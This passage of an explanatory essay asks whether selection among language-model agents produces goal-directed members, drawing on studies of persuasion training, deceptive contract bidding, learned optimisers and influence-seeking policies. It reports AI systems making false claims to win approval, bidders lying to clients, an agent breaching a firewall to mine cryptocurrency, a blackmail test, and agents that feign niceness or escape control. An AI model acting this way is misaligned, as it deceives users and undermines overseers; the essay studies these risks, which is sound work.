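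The researchers compared these results with choosing a model at random, which is what imitation would produce in the long run if it ignored payoffs. At p = 0.9 in the population of six, groups of the selected models would reach the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models chosen at random. Within the calculation, this difference is the effect of selection. The winners changed when selection was weak or when the researchers removed one of the models, so the result depends on more than population size.

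Qwen skipped the last round about as often when its payment was needed as when it wasn't. Its success therefore seems to come from responding to the round number, not from a plan to exploit its partners. Selection in a small population would favour this habit even without such a plan.

In the prompt, the researchers gave the agents the rules and the full history of contributions. They told the agents that the group "must" reach the target but didn't state a goal for the individual player. Four of the five models kept contributing even when p was 0 and nobody could lose anything by missing the target. When the researchers removed the loaded wording, Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed an average of 18 units at zero risk. When they also told agents that only their own final cash mattered, that average fell to 0.3. The selection results come from the original prompt, and selection might favour a different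 model if the agents had a stated goal.

### Training on an audience's approval

Agents can also score other agents by acting as judges. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies. Each audience member saw two messages from the same model and chose one. The researchers then trained the model to write more like the message the majority preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

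This is training instead of selection among agents. The judges also aren't members of the population, so their standard stays the same as the writer changes. The model is told its task and instructed to stay truthful and keep to the source material.

El and Zou tested each trained model against its untrained version on new products, candidates and news stories, so a win rate of 50% would mean that training had no effect on the audience. GPT-4o checked the messages for false or harmful claims. The best-known figures for sales and elections, which come from the abstract, pair a gain from one model or training method with a harm from another. The table pairs gains and harms from the same model, always trained with text feedback.

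| Task | Model | Win rate after training | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

A trained model described a watch's case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In another example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote in its post that 80 people had died. The rate of false or harmful content rose in 18 of the 20 combinations of five content types, two models and two training methods.

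People also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the untrained model's, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. Simulated customers preferred them at almost exactly the same rate.

Winning and deceiving are less closely linked than the paper's title suggests. Llama became more popular on social media while making fewer false claims. With the simpler training method, Qwen's rate of false claims in sales rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, but its win rate improved by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Something other than commercial success must account for most of that rise. Training a model on its own writing might make it more prone to exaggerate, regardless of which messages the researchers kept.

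El and Zou mainly compare their trained models with the untrained model, so these comparisons show the combined effect of audience choice and further training. A control trained on randomly chosen messages could separate the two effects.

### The experiment that is still missing

A limited search found no experiment that combines selection, scoring by peers, and members that don't know what is rewarded. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes language-model agents that learn from one another's results and vote on a shared norm, but neither the agents nor their settings are copied.

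Two studies from 2026 may come closer. *Behavior is Not Enough* examines selection pressure, among other mechanisms, in a public goods game. Huynh and colleagues also cite work by Luis Celiktemel and others on populations of evolving prompts. Those prompts collapsed into defection under selection among individuals but stayed cooperative under selection among groups. Whether either study supplies the missing combination depends on what its agents know about the payoffs and selection.

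When agents score each other, it is hard to keep them ignorant of how the experiment works, because a judge has to know that it is judging and a player has to know which moves it can make. But neither needs to know that the results affect which agents survive. For example, agents could write short product descriptions, and other agents could choose the better of two. A program would then copy and reword the prompts of the agents that won most often, without telling any of them.

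A neutral control would show whether selection was making the descriptions more exaggerated. Another version would replace the members' votes with those of a fixed outside panel. If selection increased exaggeration only when members judged one another, the cause would probably be feedback between the writers and the judges, since selection would be changing both.

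## Whether selection leaves the members without goals

Experimenters have to work to stop agents from finding out what raises their scores, and outside experiments nobody is likely to do so. An agent that works out what its customers or judges reward can act on that knowledge. If it then scores higher than agents that follow fixed habits, selection will make agents like it more common, and a population that began with only habits will end up full of members with goals.

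If this argument is right, a population can't keep a system-level goal for long while its members have none. But working out the scoring rule takes effort, and whether that effort is worthwhile depends largely on how varied the members' work is.

### Searching in advance or on the spot

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that do well by an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the cap's designer did the searching. Similarly, selection can find an instruction to keep answers short and spread it through a population of agents, which follow it without searching for anything.

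The paper is mainly about when training will produce a neural network that is itself an optimiser. But it treats genetic algorithms as a similar kind of search and uses biological evolution as an example, so its reasoning is also relevant to selection among agents.

Hubinger and colleagues measure search in bits, where each bit halves the number of policies still in contention. Suppose selection can supply P bits in total, and the agents face N situations that each need a completely different policy. Selection can spend its bits on tuning habits, which means spreading them over all N situations, or on producing an agent that searches for itself. If an agent that does x bits of searching costs f(x) bits to produce, the search that goes into each situation is

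(P − f(x)) / N + x

The last term doesn't shrink as N grows, because the agent has to search only in the situation it is actually in.

If P is 1,000 bits and each bit of searching ability takes 50 bits to produce, selection could produce either an agent that does 20 bits of searching and has no tuned habits, or one that does no searching and has 1,000/N bits of tuning for each of N situations. With 10 situations, the agent with habits has 100 bits of tuning for each and does much better. With 100 situations, it has only 10 bits for each, and the agent that searches does better. The two do equally well at 50 situations.

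As Hubinger and colleagues say, this is only a toy model, and real situations overlap, which makes habits more useful. They use the model to explain why plants evolved fairly simple responses while some animals evolved brains that can plan. They also suggest that a system that has to predict people will need some way to reason about aims, and could reuse it to pursue aims itself. The same might hold for agents that have to predict what other agents will reward.

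Selection may now have to do very little to produce an agent that can search, if it starts with a language model. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors*, an essay from an organisation that wants to build AI systems without drives, argues that models pick up goal-directed behaviour by imitating human writing, and that reinforcement learning then strengthens it. The essay cites a December 2025 report by Alibaba researchers that an agent had opened a connection through the company's firewall and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. LawZero concedes that some of the laboratory evidence is contrived. In one experiment, a Claude model stopped resorting to blackmail once researchers told it to put ethical principles first.

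The essay is about single models, but it matters for populations built from them. If the model that all the members share can already pursue goals, selection only has to find a prompt that brings out that ability rather than create it.

### Policies that seek influence

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano warns that selection might produce members that want influence. Developers try out huge numbers of policies and keep those that score well in training. Once the policies understand the world well enough, he argues, one that wants influence will also score well, because a good score is a way to get influence. He thinks the worry also applies without gradient descent, when the trial and error takes place across a whole economy of interacting agents.

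However, an influence-seeker that only scores as well as an honest worker has no advantage over it. The number of influence-seekers would then depend on how often variation produces them, which Christiano says he doesn't know. Variation might produce them often, because many different goals would give a policy a reason to seek influence, whereas the intended goal is specific. But developers modify successful policies a little at a time, so they may get policies that do roughly the right thing before any policy is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

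Influence-seekers would have an advantage if they could gain copies in ways that the official score doesn't measure, such as by making themselves hard to replace. Overseers could try to favour agents that seem nice and straightforward, but this gives influence-seekers a reason to seem that way. Christiano thinks suppressing influence-seekers works only while the overseers have some advantage in knowledge over them.

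Even if selection gives the members goals, these may differ from the population's goal. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to find the door in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and its training score is the same either way. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet many people choose not to have children. In a market that pays for short answers, a population of agents that seek influence would move towards shorter answers, but each member would write them only to gain influence.

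The argument from varied work therefore gives reason to doubt that members could have no goals at all, but much less reason to doubt that a population could pursue something none of its members wants for its own sake.

### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

An agent that can see its results may adapt to a scoring rule very quickly. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents compete for contracts in 50 scenarios. In one, a clothing brand wants an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. A junior developer can build it for $3,500 but needs 21 days. A senior architect needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can meet both the budget and the deadline, and the client knows only what the bidders say about themselves.

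Each bidder's instructions tell it to persuade the client to choose it. After a session of five rounds, the bidder learns whether it won, reads the client's feedback and rewrites its strategy once. GPT-4o plays the client. It also acts as an auditor, comparing the bidders' statements with their private profiles and counting the false claims. The researchers tested six models that were current in late 2025. These are the results, before and after the rewrite, when the instructions didn't mention deception:

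| Model | Contracts won | Sessions with a false claim | False claims per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 3.6 → 3.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 3.0 → 3.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 3.5 → 3.8 |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 3.5 → 3.9 |
| Grok-4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 3.3 → 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 3.1 → 3.5 |

The bidders lied in most sessions before they had learned anything, and the rewriting made them only a little more likely to lie. The number of contracts they won rose much more. The size of this increase is hard to interpret because the "before" figures match those from a version with single bids, in which neither bidder won more than 10% of the time, although the client was supposed to choose one of the two.

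Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerged as an evolutionarily stable strategy. Their experiment can't establish this, because it involved learning, not selection, and nobody tested whether a few honest bidders could spread among the dishonest. The bidders also had a goal from the start, since they were instructed to win.

The experiment gives some support to one step in the argument that selection would not leave the members without goals. An agent that wants to win and can see its results may change its strategy after a single session, whereas a population of fixed prompts needs several rounds of copying to change. A control in which bidders rewrote their strategies without seeing the results would show how much that information helped.

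What the bidders learned also depended on the client. The client was instructed to check whether each bidder had explicitly promised to meet the requirements, so a false promise could pass. In another version, Ying and colleagues warned bidders not to lie, because getting caught would ruin their reputation. Gemini then won every contract in a sample of ten scenarios, but it still made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after reflecting freely.

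### When habits are enough

Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so Hubinger and colleagues argue that training need not produce a player that plans. They suggest that keeping AI systems to narrow tasks could make learned optimisers less likely. Penalising running time should also help, because it favours doing the search in advance. The charge for tokens in the arithmetic market was roughly this kind of penalty, and it favoured agents that did less working on each problem.

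A narrow task isn't always enough to leave the members without goals. A turn-by-turn route through a long, complicated maze takes many instructions, while a general method for solving mazes is fairly short. If selection favours short policies, it may produce agents that use the general method even though they only see one maze.

The speed of reproduction matters too. Suppose agents with a certain habit earn 10 units a round when conditions suit it and 5 when they don't. A "modeller" works out the conditions afresh each round, which uses up 1 unit, so it always earns 9. Agents leave copies in proportion to their earnings. If agents with the right habit start at 1% of the population and modellers make up the rest, the ratio of habit-followers to modellers grows by a factor of 10/9 each round, and the habit-followers outnumber the modellers after 44 rounds.

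If conditions change every 20 rounds, the habit spreads to only about 8% of the population before it becomes the wrong one and collapses, so most members are still modellers. If conditions change every 200 rounds, the habit has almost eliminated the modellers long before the change, and a copying mistake may then produce a new habit that replaces it. The outcome depends on the number of generations between changes, so a population that reproduces quickly can rely on habits where a slower one would need modellers.

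Making agents easy to replace has a similar effect. Suppose modelling uses 1 unit of resources a round and prevents a failure that would otherwise happen in 5% of rounds. If a failure uses up 4 units, including those needed to replace the agent, modelling saves only 0.2 units a round, which is less than it uses. If a failure uses up 100 units, modelling saves 5 units a round, which is much more than it uses.

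Members also need information to model anything, and the agents in the arithmetic market had no information about their earnings. They still had a goal, since they were prompted to answer arithmetic problems, but the charge for tokens moved the population away from that goal.

### When a group becomes an individual

Selection can also shift from the members to the group. In what biologists call "major transitions" in evolution, things that had reproduced independently became parts of a larger unit. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) gives several examples: genes joined into chromosomes, two kinds of ancient microbe merged into the complex cell, single cells gave rise to bodies, and some animals formed societies with a reproductive division of labor. In each case, the parts came to succeed or fail at reproducing together.

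This works only if something suppresses competition among the parts. A cell that divides faster than its neighbours leaves more copies within the body, but it may kill the body. Without that suppression, in the terms of the Price equation, selection within groups would undo what selection between groups achieves. Animal bodies limit the problem by reserving reproduction for a germline, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm. A skin cell that divides too fast usually leaves no lasting descendants, because they die with the body. But some cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish can pass from one animal to another, and they now evolve as separate lineages that harm their hosts.

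Over time, the parts can lose most of their independence. Mitochondria, which supply complex cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria. They have lost most of their genes and now work under the control of the nucleus.

A human body is therefore a group that can have a goal none of its members has, such as learning Italian. But suppressing competition isn't enough to produce goals like this. The cells of an oak also share a fate, and Hubinger and colleagues describe plants as not trying to achieve anything. A person's goals depend on a brain that can model the world and plan. If a group of AI agents stopped competing among themselves, the group might become very well adapted and still have no goals, unless some part of it could model the world and plan as a brain does.

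METR's August 2026 report describes the July incident in which OpenAI agents acted together against Hugging Face. Those agents were pursuing an assigned task, so their coordination doesn't show that a group can have a goal when its members have none.

### Hens selected by the cage

Breeders can select whole groups without waiting for a major transition. Hens sharing a cage often peck one another, sometimes fatally, and farmers trim their beaks to limit the injuries. In an experiment begun in 1982, Muir tried to breed the problem out of White Leghorns (*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, 1996). He housed hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each family as a whole. Each cage held nine hens, according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*. For comparison, Muir kept an unselected line with one bird to a cage.

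Annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. Most of the change in survival had occurred by the third generation. Average survival rose from 169 days a year to 348. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237, although the eggs were no heavier.

Mortality among unselected hens caged alone was 9.1%, and the selected hens died no more often than that in shared cages. This comparison doesn't show how unselected hens would have fared in shared cages that year, so better conditions might explain some of the improvement. But conditions would have to be much better to explain a fall in mortality of 59 percentage points in four generations.

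Selecting the best individual birds can have the opposite effect, because a hen may do well at her cage mates' expense. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) report in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* that individual selection from the same original stock of hens made survival worse. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes a similar result in quail. When breeders ignored the birds' effects on their cage mates, 23 cycles of selection for weight produced no gain, and more birds died. The birds grew heavier when breeders took these effects into account.

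Muir and colleagues also tested whether it matters which birds share a cage. They bred quail for weight at 43 days, keeping sixteen birds to a cage, and counted any bird that died as weighing nothing. In one line, cage mates had the same father, and in the other they came from different families. In both lines, they chose individual birds to breed, but estimated each bird's value partly from its relatives' weights. In a family cage, a bird that bullied its cage mates therefore lowered its own estimate. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per cycle in the family cages, with 6.6% mortality, and by 0.13 grams in the mixed cages, with 8.5% mortality.

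Selection among groups can work even when the groups aren't families. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes experiments in which group selection raised or lowered the population size of flour beetles in groups that researchers had formed at random.

Muir's method changed the hens without giving the cages a goal. The goal of fewer deaths was Muir's, and a hen could serve it just by pecking less. The hens presumably still wanted food and space as much as before. A company that kept its best teams of AI agents might likewise end up with agents that don't obstruct one another, although each still pursues its own task and none aims at the team's success.

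### Could humans and AI become one individual?

Rainey asks whether humans and AI systems could go through a major transition together. He would call such a transition autogenic because one partner, AI, originated within the lineage of the other. He acknowledges that his analysis is speculative.

A human and an AI could form a new individual only if the combination reproduced. A powerful AI system that guided human affairs without reproducing could change which people had the most children, but this alone wouldn't make it part of a new individual. AI systems that copied themselves might form lasting partnerships with people, as once-independent microbes did, if something kept conflicts between the partners in check. Society could instead ensure that every child received an AI system derived from the ones its parents had used. Each pair of human and AI would then have descendants that resembled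 it, and selection could act on the pairs. This would be slow, since a human generation takes about 25 years. Developers would replace their models many times in that period, and whatever the AI passed on would have to survive every replacement.

Rainey's example of businesses seems closer to current conditions. Companies vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. Suppose a company stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system. Someone could copy the system to a new site, where it would recruit staff, and the new company would resemble its parent. Competition would favour the combinations of business and AI that most reliably produced others like themselves, and people would tend to keep their jobs if they complied with the AI's routines.

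The employees would still have goals, such as earning a living, and they could leave for a rival. This would make them more like Muir's hens than the cells of a body. Even so, the business could spread a way of working that none of them had wanted. Rainey warns that humans could eventually become like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, because selection on the combination would not be affected by which partner came first. That would require each person's prospects to depend so heavily on the business that nobody could gain by leaving or competing with colleagues.

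## How to tell a selected population from something that wants

Over 25 rounds of the token market, the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160. A single agent that had discovered the charge and wanted to save money might have produced much the same graph. To tell the selected population from such an agent, someone would have to interfere with each and compare their responses.

Five differences are worth testing. Something that wants an outcome can change its behaviour quickly when the consequences change, and it can accept a loss now for a gain later. A single goal explains what it does in different settings. It may act to protect that goal, and something inside it stores the goal and guides its actions. A population that merely evolves towards an outcome may lack some or all of these traits.

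### Trying many options and steering one

In *Selection vs Control*, the AI researcher Abram Demski separates two things that people call optimisation. A selection process tries many options, gets feedback on each, and keeps the best, while a control process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has to steer by what its sensors detect on the way, because it can't fly a thousand routes and choose the one that hit. Every turn it makes affects which turns are still possible.

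Some systems combine selection and control. A chess program controls the game, because it can't take back a bad move, but it chooses each move by searching through many possibilities. Natural selection is harder to classify. Demski counts it as selection because it tries out many variants, yet it has no practice period in which the results don't matter. The arithmetic market also mixes the two. Its program searches for profitable prompts, but every prompt it tries has to cover its costs during the search. Demski also considers that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

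Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so when disturbed. The definition doesn't depend on what is doing the optimising. A ball in a valley qualifies, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. So does a tree, which keeps growing towards its full size after losing a branch. Billiard balls don't qualify, because nudging a moving ball changes where the balls stop.

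Some selected populations meet Flint's definition of an optimising system, and others don't. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population with some defectors moves towards universal defection, and it continues to do so if someone adds a few cooperators. In the continuous version of rock-paper-scissors, adding a few rock agents shifts the population onto a different loop, where it stays. A satellite behaves the same way after a push, and it is another of Flint's examples of a system that isn't optimising. But Flint also says that a tree is an optimising system without being a goal-directed agent, so a system can meet his definition without wanting anything.

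In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes two uses of the word "agent" in biology. Sometimes the agent is an evolved organism, as when a biologist describes a bird as trying to raise as many chicks as it can. At other times it is natural selection itself, which people imagine choosing the variants it prefers. In the arithmetic market, the corresponding claims would be that a particular agent is trying to be brief and that the market wants brief answers. The instruction "Silence is mandatory" is evidence that the agent is trying to be brief, but not that the process that spread the instruction wanted anything.

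### How fast behaviour changes

Suppose the researchers had switched the arithmetic market from one payment rule to the other halfway through a run. Pilgrim and colleagues didn't try this, so what follows is a calculation and not an experimental result. The token market replaced an average of 1.99 of its twenty agents per round, and the accuracy market replaced 0.74. At those rates, the number of replacements would equal the number of members after

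20 / 1.99 ≈ 10 rounds in the token market

20 / 0.74 ≈ 27 rounds in the accuracy market

An agent that knew about the new rule could change its answers in the very next round.

The figures of 10 and 27 are only a rough guide. Some replacements would remove recent arrivals, so a few of the original agents could still be there at the end. But a sudden change might bankrupt agents much faster than a steady rule does. By the final round of the accuracy market, agents were writing 443 tokens per answer. Under the token rule, an agent writing that much would lose 343 units a round, so it would be bankrupt by the third round if it had 1000 units, or by the sixth if it had saved 2000.

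Savings would therefore slow the population's response, and the way the program chooses parents would slow it further. The program ranks survivors by their average profit over all the rounds they have played, and for a while after the switch that average would mostly reflect what they earned under the old rule.

One test is to stop copying the agents and then change the consequences of their actions. The population in the arithmetic market would go on answering as before, whereas a group of agents that wanted money and could see their earnings would still adapt. This is a better test than speed alone, because bacteria can evolve resistance to a drug within days, while a government department that sincerely wants to change its procedures can take years.

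### Accepting a loss for a later gain

Selection favours whatever leaves more copies now, so it is bad at passing through a worse state to reach a better one. In the earlier example of two data formats, agents that all use format B get 1 each. They would get 2 each if they all used format A, but an agent that switches alone gets nothing.

A planner could move the population from format B to format A. Suppose it converts 10% of the agents to A in every round. The average payoff drops to 0.83, then 0.72, then 0.67, and stays below 1 for six rounds. By then, the agents have lost an average of 1.47 units each compared with staying on B. But the average payoff reaches 1.07 in the seventh round and 2 in the tenth, when the total gains first exceed the total losses. A planner that cared about total payoffs over twenty rounds would make the switch. Selection would reverse it after the first round,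 because the converts would earn less than everyone else.

Since chance could also carry the population across eventually, an experimenter would have to check whether it makes such crossings promptly and repeatedly.

It also matters who makes the investment and who benefits. A squirrel that buries nuts gives up food today and eats it in winter. Selection can produce this habit even if the squirrel has no foresight, because squirrels that bury nuts are more likely to survive and breed. In the arithmetic market, an agent could in principle have lost money for a few rounds and recovered. But if it ran out of money first, the program would remove it, even if it was about to become profitable.

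Failing this test doesn't prove that a system wants nothing. Plenty of people want to be rich and never save.

### One goal across different settings

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the predictive view of goals into a calculation. They compare two descriptions of the same behaviour. A device reacts to its inputs, for example by turning right whenever there is a wall ahead. An agent, in their narrower use of the word, tries to bring about some outcome. If D is the probability of the observed behaviour on the device description, A is its probability on the agent description, and the two descriptions seemed equally likely beforehand, then

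probability that it is an agent = A / (A + D)

The paper tested this on a triangle moving around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible device was a table that gave a reaction to every combination of the square ahead and the last move. Each possible agent wanted to reach one of the balloons but could make mistakes. The odds below follow from the paper's probabilities.

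| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 250 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The triangle in the third row wasted 30 steps, but the balloon was so hard to reach that a goal still explained the triangle's path much better than a table of reactions did. Another triangle headed for the magenta balloon, turned back before reaching it, and went to the green one. It counted as an agent only when the calculation allowed for an occasional change of goal.

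Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on the borderline, because its reactions and its goal are about equally simple to describe. AlphaGo's policy network, which picks moves in the board game Go, is easier to describe by its goal. It can play well by reacting to the position without searching ahead, but a full description of its reactions would be an enormous list of numbers, while its goal is just to win.

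They didn't test a selected population. In such a test, the replicator equation would be the device description, since it gives the next mix of variants from the current mix and the payoffs. For the token market, "it seeks short answers" is about as brief as the equation and predicts much the same behavior, so the population might be a borderline case, like the thermostat. In rock-paper-scissors, the equation still predicts the cycle, but no simple goal does.

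The result also depends on which goals the observer considers. All four goals in the grid were balloons, so a triangle whose goal was to visit every corner might have been classified as a device. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a model's internal workings. Orseau and colleagues accept that their probability is subjective. But two observers who agree on the candidate descriptions can still find out which one predicts better.

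Instead of choosing between two labels, we can score how goal-directed a system is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, 2024) proposes a utility function for the system, works out how something optimising that function would be expected to behave, and measures how well this predicts the system's actual behaviour. A low score could mean that the system doesn't have that goal, or that it has the goal but is bad at achieving it.

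Varying the difficulty of the task is one way to separate these possibilities. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a language-model agent that had to reach a target in a grid. The agent did worse as the task became harder, but it did about as well when the researchers changed the grid without changing the difficulty. We would expect this from an agent that was pursuing the target with limited skill. An agent that had memorised routes would probably have had trouble with the altered grids.

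### Protecting the goal

Someone who wants to finish a novel has a reason to refuse a drug that would remove the wish to write, because they would then never finish it. A system with a goal might likewise resist changes to the goal. Resisting such changes is different from recovering from a disturbance. A tree can sprout a new trunk from its stump, but it does nothing to stop a plant breeder from changing its descendants.

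Some conventions in the naming games were robust in the same way as the tree. The agents only repeated what had worked for them, and none tried to keep out the stubborn agents that used the other letter.

Selection can produce something that looks more like protection. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned that imperfect control over copying can favour systems that escape it. When it does, the population becomes better at resisting control, even if no member had that aim.

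Researchers could help distinguish the two by announcing a change before making it. Suppose they announce that the charge for tokens will end in ten rounds. Until the charge ends, the announcement changes nobody's earnings, so selection can't respond to it. A system that wanted short answers and understood the announcement could act immediately, for example by trying to persuade the researchers to keep the charge. If the members are language models, some might object for their own reasons, such as fear of replacement, so the researchers would have to check what they were trying to protect.

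There is some evidence of this kind of behaviour in single models, such as the blackmail experiment that LawZero cites, though part of it comes from contrived tests. The agents in the arithmetic market could not influence the payment rule, so that market experiment couldn't have revealed an attempt to protect it.

### Something inside that stores the goal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a reason to look inside a system for its goal. Having a goal means preferring one outcome to another, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. Nothing about the world forces that preference on the program, and someone could build one that tried to lose. Because the preference is arbitrary, the system needs some persistent state to record it.

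Systems differ greatly in how easily that state can be changed, a property Flint calls retargetability. Changing a few places in a robot's memory might make it carry a vase to a different spot just as skillfully. No such tiny change will make a ball roll anywhere but the bottom of the valley. Trees are in between, because giving a tree differently shaped leaves would mean changing the DNA in all its cells.

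*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, proposes tests that intervene on a system to find out whether it stores and stabilises information about a goal or only appears to have one. A simple test of this sort would be to find the part that seems to store the goal and change only that part. The part probably did store the goal if the system then overcomes obstacles on its way to a different target, but it was probably doing something else if the system just becomes clumsy.

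A thermostat passes this test when someone turns the dial, so storing a target isn't sufficient for wanting. The token market passes only if we count the program that pays and replaces the agents as part of the population. Suppose a researcher rewrote every prompt to tell the agents to show their full working, but kept the charge. Answers would get longer at first, and then selection would favour any shorter ones that appeared. If the researcher instead removed the charge and left the prompts alone, the pressure towards shorter answers would disappear. The direction of selection therefore depends on the program's rule and not on the prompts, which store what past selection has favoured.

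A language-model agent's task is usually stated in its prompt, but it is harder to tell whether the model converts that task into something that guides its actions. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) studies attention heads, the components of a language model that pick out relevant information from earlier text. It identifies a group of heads whose combined output carries rich information about the context and about what the model will do next. This is good evidence of an internal state linked to action, but planning the next step falls far short of having a lasting goal.

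The same paper cites an account by Cohen and Levesque (1990) that suggests a stricter test. An agent should keep pursuing a goal until it succeeds or realises that success is impossible, and then drop it. A researcher could therefore check whether the internal signal persists through interruptions and disappears when the task is finished. A selected population has no equivalent of finishing, because selection would continue to favour shorter answers for as long as the token charge applied, even after the answers had become useless.

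### Groups that are more than their members

The five tests treat the population as one system, so we need a way to tell when a group is more than a collection of individuals. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) asked whether a group contains information that its members don't have separately. For example, some stairwells have a light with a switch at each end. The position of one switch doesn't tell you whether the light is on, but the positions of both do. Synergy is information that is available only from the parts together.

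Riedl had groups of ten language-model agents play a guessing game. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They couldn't see one another's guesses and didn't know how many others there were.

The game is hard because agents that all respond in the same way overshoot. Suppose the target is 57 and each of ten agents guesses 5, for a total of 50. If they all go up by 1, the total is 60, and if they all go back down by 1, it is 50 again. To hit 57, seven agents have to go up by 1 while three stay at 5.

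Each of the three conditions had 200 groups, all using GPT-4.1. In one condition, the agents received only the rules. In another, each agent also had a persona with a name, an occupation and a personality. In the third, agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do.

One of Riedl's measures compares how well the group's error predicts its next error with how well the individual guesses predict it:

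S = I(error now; next error) − sum over agents of I(agent's guess now; next error)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If S is positive, the group's error contains more predictive information than the sum of its members' contributions. But S can be negative even when there is synergy, because information that several agents share gets subtracted several times.

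Riedl found evidence of synergy in all three conditions by pooling the groups and by using estimates that correct for bias, which were significantly above zero in each condition. Tested individually, only about 3.5% of the groups passed the usual 0.05 threshold, fewer than the 5% expected by chance.

The conditions differed more clearly in how the agents coordinated. Personas made agents more likely to settle into different roles, and the instruction to think about others strengthened this effect. The current guesses of three agents jointly helped predict the group's next error only when agents had that instruction. Even then, the best pair's guesses predicted it about as well as all three, so the groups seem to have become stable through simple alignment rather than elaborate combinations.

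Groups in the three conditions solved the game about equally often. Neither synergy nor redundancy, the information that agents share, predicted success by itself, but groups that had both did better. Riedl also tested four other models. Three succeeded about as often as GPT-4.1, while the small Llama 8B usually kept overshooting.

The experiment can't show that a group has a goal its members lack, because Riedl gave every agent the goal and selected none of them. He also warns against taking synergy as a sign of sophisticated thought, since it occurs in very simple systems. Coordination of the kind he measured therefore doesn't prove that a group wants something. Selection can also move a population without it, since the arithmetic market's population moved steadily although its agents did nothing together.

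### Does talk of goals explain anything extra?

Even if a population passed several of these tests, calling it an agent might add nothing to an explanation based on selection. Biologists are having the same argument about organisms. Some hold that every living thing is an agent, able to direct itself towards goals with or without a nervous system, and that neither its physiology nor natural selection can explain this ability. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* takes this side, and traces how scientists since the seventeenth century came to see organisms as clockwork set in motion by God or mechanical forces, with no active part of their own.

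*Biological agency*, a paper in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, rejects the agency view as theoretically unsound. According to the paper, there is no evidence that this view could advance experimental research, and feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection and work at many scales already explain what it was supposed to explain.

Explaining a system by its goals can be useful even if those goals aren't an additional cause. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, point out that such an explanation can be shorter than a step-by-step account of a mechanism, take less computation, and suggest hypotheses about what something is for. They warn that it can also leave things out, and they want grounds for deciding which systems are candidates for this kind of explanation.

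This standard seems right for selected populations too. In the arithmetic market, the researchers knew the payment rule and could measure how rewording changed the prompts, so adding that the population wanted short answers would predict nothing new. In an open economy, where nobody knows exactly what determines which agents people copy, assuming that a population is moving towards some outcome could be a useful guess that leads someone to look for the cause. If a population also crossed payoff valleys promptly or acted on advance warnings, the replicator equation would no longer be enough to explain its behaviour, and the case for treating it as something that wants would be much stronger.

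### The five tests applied to four systems

The table applies the tests to two machines whose workings we know, the arithmetic market and a language-model agent with a task. The actor and critic are the simple pair from the worked example. Some entries follow from a system's design rather than from an experiment.

The evidence on whether language-model agents adapt to consequences is mixed. Agents adapted quickly in the naming game, but most models in the collective-risk game kept contributing when there was nothing to lose. The evidence on whether they accept losses is also ambiguous, because Claude agents in the donor game may have given to build their reputations or simply because they were inclined to be generous.

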